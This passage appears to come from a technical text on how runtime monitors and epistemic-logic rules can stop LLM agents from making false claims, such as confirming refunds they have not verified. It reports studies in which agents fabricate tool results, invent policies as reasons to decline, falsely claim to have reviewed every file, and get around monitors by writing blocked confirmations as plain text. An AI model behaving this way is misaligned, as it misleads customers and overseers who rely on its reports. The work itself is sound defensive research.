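When the data are stale or the tool returns the wrong result, "yes" may be false even though the agent has followed the rule. In the case of the deleted reply, if the monitor keeps the full record and blocks every "yes" for which E(r) is false, each "yes" that reaches the customer is true, although the agent no longer knows it. This is consistent with Moses's theorem that an agent must know the necessary conditions of its conscious actions, because the monitor helps to decide whether the message goes out, so sending it is not a conscious action of the agent alone. The agent and the monitor together know that the refund has gone through.

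When the agent knows without a check, the rule blocks a justified answer. This usually does little harm, because the agent can run the check and then answer. The developer could also accept a notice of success as evidence, but that would require the same assumptions about notices as about status checks. Accepting silence as evidence is riskier, because notices can get lost, as in deployment B.

The rule replaces only the assertion rule. Let F(r) be the condition that a status check for r has returned "failed", which is final. Two further rules replace the answering and abstention rules:

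□((ask(r) ∧ E(r)) → complete(r))

□((ask(r) ∧ ¬E(r) ∧ ¬F(r)) → (abstain(r) ∨ lookup(r))).

The developer would add a matching rule for telling the customer that a refund has failed.

#### Results that look successful

A tool can report success and still return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested how models respond to this. The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, forced the model to call a tool, and always returned an unusable result. They called a reply dishonest if it gave a value that the result could not support, or declined for a false reason such as an invented policy. The table gives the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on the 688 questions the tools were designed to answer. The prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

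| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout | 0.0% |
| "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

A monitor that accepted any reply marked "ok" would make the same mistake. It has to check the status of the refund itself and the time that status applies to. The developer can also make the tool return an error whenever the value is missing or malformed. This should help because the model almost never misled anyone about failures marked as errors.

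The researchers also changed the prompt to require the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before its answer. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. They fell only to 6.5 per cent when the prompt told the model to verify the result but did not name a way to report failure. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its reply was honest more than 99 per cent of the time, so a monitor can treat the declaration as a sign that the agent lacks the value. But every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment does not show how often the extra line makes a model reject a good result.

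### Enforcing the rule while the agent runs

A monitor can check a record afterwards, or it can stop a forbidden action before it happens. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system of the latter kind called Agent-C. The developer writes rules such as "before showing an order, identify the customer who owns it". Agent-C keeps a trace of the run, which lists each tool call with its inputs, its output and any relevant facts about the tools' data just before the call. It then works as follows:

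1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order, and provisionally adds the call to the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.
4. If one exists, the call runs and its output joins the trace. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message.

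The solver has to consider how the run could continue because some rules concern the future. For example, an agent that must close every file it opens breaks the rule only if the run ends with a file still open. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules so far and Agent-C allows a tool call, the extended trace also complies.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. With Agent-C, every run followed the policy. We would expect this from the theorem if the rules express the policy correctly, so the number of tasks the agents completed without breaking the policy is more informative.

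| Model and setting | Followed the policy without Agent-C | Completed the task within the policy, without Agent-C | Completed the task within the policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy, for example by sending a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

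#### Applying it to the refund claim

Agent-C checks tool calls, but it does not check the content of ordinary replies. When the model writes text for the customer, the solver determines only whether the run may end at that point. The sentence "Your refund has gone through" would therefore pass, whatever the record contained. The developer would have to turn the claim into a tool call that sends a fixed message. Kamath and colleagues did something similar for customers' consent by adding a tool whose only function is to record it in the trace. With invented tool names, the refund rule would be:

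`before(confirm_refund(refund_id = r), True, f:get_refund_status(refund_id = s), s == r && output(f) == "succeeded")`

This requires a status check for refund r to have returned "succeeded" before the agent confirms that refund. It does not cover reversals, because a check from last week would satisfy it even if the bank sent the money back yesterday. Agent-C lets the developer add a condition on the refund's current status, which the system reads just before the message goes out.

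However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. In the refund example, the bank can change these data. The theorem still guarantees that the agent follows the written rule, but whether the refund is complete depends on how quickly the shop's data reflect the bank's decisions.

The model must also not make the same claim in ordinary text. It is easier for a program to find such claims in replies than to judge whether they are true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* used simple text patterns to separate claims of success from admissions of failure, and the results agreed with human labels in 91.5 per cent of 200 sampled cases. This error rate is too high for a strict guarantee, so for important statuses the shop may prefer to have ordinary software write the whole message.

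#### Knowledge in the literature on agent safety

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety requirements for agents. It defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about the agent's actions and the states in which the agent performs them. The definition doesn't mention knowledge, so "never confirm a refund without knowing that it went through" counts as a safety property only after someone replaces "knowing" with a condition on actions and states. The review's classification lists six kinds of method, including temporal logic, theorem proving and probabilistic models, but has no category for epistemic logic.

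The translation can go wrong. On one benchmark, between 25 and 34 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had better results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the agent did as well with the shop rules it wrote as with handwritten ones, but they tested only one policy, in a different formal language. A translator might easily drop "for this refund" from the refund rule, and the agent could then confirm one refund because another had succeeded. Testing the translated rule on a record with two refunds would reveal the mistake.

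According to Dantas and colleagues, runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce requirements, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They describe a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. A refund agent could similarly get around a monitor by writing a blocked confirmation as ordinary text. Agent-C's higher completion rates show that enforcement need not reduce task completion so much, perhaps because Agent-C has the model look for a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their review's nine main claims as very low in certainty, including claims that rest on only one or two studies.

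### Perfect recall and shortened conversations

The monitor may keep the full record, but the agent often does not. KLTL, like many results about knowledge over time, assumes perfect recall, which means that the agent's local state always determines everything it has observed so far. If such an agent cannot distinguish two points, its history of local states is the same at both.

Suppose an agent has perfect recall and always knows the time. Let ○φ mean that φ is true at the next moment. The following principle then holds:

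K○φ → ○Kφ.

If the agent knows that φ will be true at the next moment, it will know φ when that moment comes. To prove this, suppose the agent knows ○φ at the point (r, t), and take any point (r′, t + 1) that it cannot distinguish from (r, t + 1). By perfect recall, it could not distinguish (r′, t) from (r, t) either. Since it knew ○φ at (r, t), ○φ is true at (r′, t), so φ is true at (r′, t + 1). Since φ is true at every such point, the agent knows φ at (r, t + 1). It follows that once the agent knows a fact that never changes, such as "the service returned 'succeeded' on Monday", it knows that fact forever.

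A language model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. When the window fills, the software running many agents replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent then cannot distinguish two histories that lead to the same summary and the same later text. There are far more possible histories than short summaries, so some histories must share a summary, and the agent lacks perfect recall.

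The refund rule, however, requires only that two histories never lead to the same context if E(r) is true in one and false in the other, so it does not need perfect recall. A context containing only "The agent checked the refund's status" fails this test, because the result could have been "succeeded" or "accepted". It would pass if it instead contained "Refund 4417 returned 'succeeded' on Monday at 14:05, and no reversal has arrived since".

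Both introspection axioms still hold after the agent loses the result. The agent no longer knows that the refund has gone through, but it can tell this from its local state and run the check again. A false summary is more dangerous because the model will later treat its own mistake as evidence, for example if it summarises "accepted" as "refund confirmed". The developer can avoid this by having ordinary software copy every status from the record into the new context.

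OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes the problem in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says each compaction, which compresses the context into a summary, can leave out details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. A new experimental feature lets the model keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compacting them. Earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can find a test result even if its notes omit it.

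Whether an agent with this feature still knows the omitted result depends on what its local state includes. If the local state includes the searchable archive, the agent has the information, but in the algorithmic sense it does not know the result until a search finds it. The agent has to recognise that something is missing from its notes before it can search.

A model may fail to use text even when it is in its context window. On a test of finding items in very long inputs, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent at the longest lengths OpenAI reports, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74 per cent.

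### False claims of completed work

Comparing agents' final reports with their tool-call records also shows how often the reports are wrong. *MCAIR* (2026) defines two functions for this comparison. The first is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, the second is 1 if the agent claims completion in its final report, and each is otherwise 0. If only the second is 1, the agent has made a false claim. If only the first is 1, the agent has finished the task without saying so, which is comparable to failing to report something it knows.

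Smyth and colleagues made such a comparison with *OverclaimBench*, in which agents review a set of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service. They tested 12 models from 2026 on five scenarios, usually with 20 runs each, for 1,140 runs in total. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file.

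The agents left at least one file completely unread in 68 per cent of runs. In 53 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, in another 27 per cent it did not disclose the gap, and in the remaining 20 per cent it admitted the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either of the first two ways ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

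The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. In another experiment, the researchers required some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Delegation increased the number of files covered, but at least 83 per cent of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

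These agents had access to the list of files and the record of what they had read, so under the local-state definition they knew that they had not read everything. A monitor that allowed "I have reviewed every file" only when the record contained text from each one would have stopped the false claims in this study, but it would not guarantee a thorough review. Among runs that covered every file by the lenient measure, 18 per cent read less than half of the lines. Even when all the evidence for a defect was in the agent's context, the agent failed to report the defect 17 per cent of the time.

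The scenarios were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. OpenAI reports an internal result in which GPT-6 Astra, which the study did not include, was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do. That result does not cover claims about what the model has done.

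*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found the same behaviour in accounts from users. It counted 679 cases in which an agent misreported its own actions, and 213 in which it misdescribed its environment. People are more likely to write about an agent that has failed them, so we cannot use these counts to estimate how common the problem is.

#### Records as evidence for a monitor

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also compared ways to detect false claims. On customer-service tasks, language models acting as judges read the whole conversation but barely separated false claims of success from real successes. The best AUROC was below 0.65, even when the judges were given the exact task requirements. They tended to rate runs with confident closing messages as successes. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. When each method could flag 10 per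 cent of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72 per cent of the false claims and the best judge caught 13 per cent. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

The study also tested older models on AppWorld, a set of tasks in email, payment and shopping apps. Agents declare success or failure in a database field. Of the failed runs that included a declaration, 76 per cent declared success. A classifier that saw only the sequence of tool calls separated these false claims from failures that agents reported honestly with an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. The false claims often followed a long series of calls that read data without changing anything. Without training a classifier, a shop can use the record to block an agent from saying it has submitted a refund unless the record contains a successful submission.

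### Confidence in success

When no rule covers a task, one possible substitute is the agent's estimate of its own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. They extended P(IK), the probability that a model knows an answer, to the probability that an agent will succeed at a task. A separate instance of the same model gave the estimate before, at three points during, and after the work. This instance could read the code but not run it.

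| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and hardly separated successes from failures. For all three models, estimates made beforehand were slightly better than those made after seeing the finished work, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the model more confident. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

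Instructing the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so recalibration would have done as well or better without the extra work. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad solutions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asking several models did not help much. When asked before the work whether an agent would succeed, all three agreed on 87 per cent of tasks but were right on only 13 per cent of those.

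*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across benchmarks and methods. These models are no longer the newest, but the results are a strong reason not to accept an agent's confidence as evidence that it has finished a task. For a programming task, the record can include better evidence, such as the results of tests the agent did not write.

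### Deciding to look something up

The abstention rule lets an agent call a tool when it lacks information, but the agent has to notice that information is missing and act on it. *OverclaimBench* is indirect evidence that agents often do not. The agents were asked to review every file and had the tools to open them all, yet most runs ended with some files unopened. The benchmark does not show whether the agents overlooked those files or decided that they did not matter.

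In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success on the easiest tasks made 23 tool calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks the pattern reversed, with 51 calls for false claims and 34 for admitted failures. Stopping too early may explain some false claims on easy tasks, but a long search does not show that an agent found what it needed.

Having an agent track its uncertainty to decide when to ask for clarification may also lower its success rate. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the average success rate across five models and five benchmarks was 28.6 per cent with the simplest method of estimating uncertainty, and 27.8 and 27.0 per cent with two more elaborate ones. The drop is small, and better questions could justify it where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

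The developer can require a lookup however confident the agent is, as with facts learned in training. A customer's question about a refund can trigger the status check, though the query will occasionally be unnecessary.
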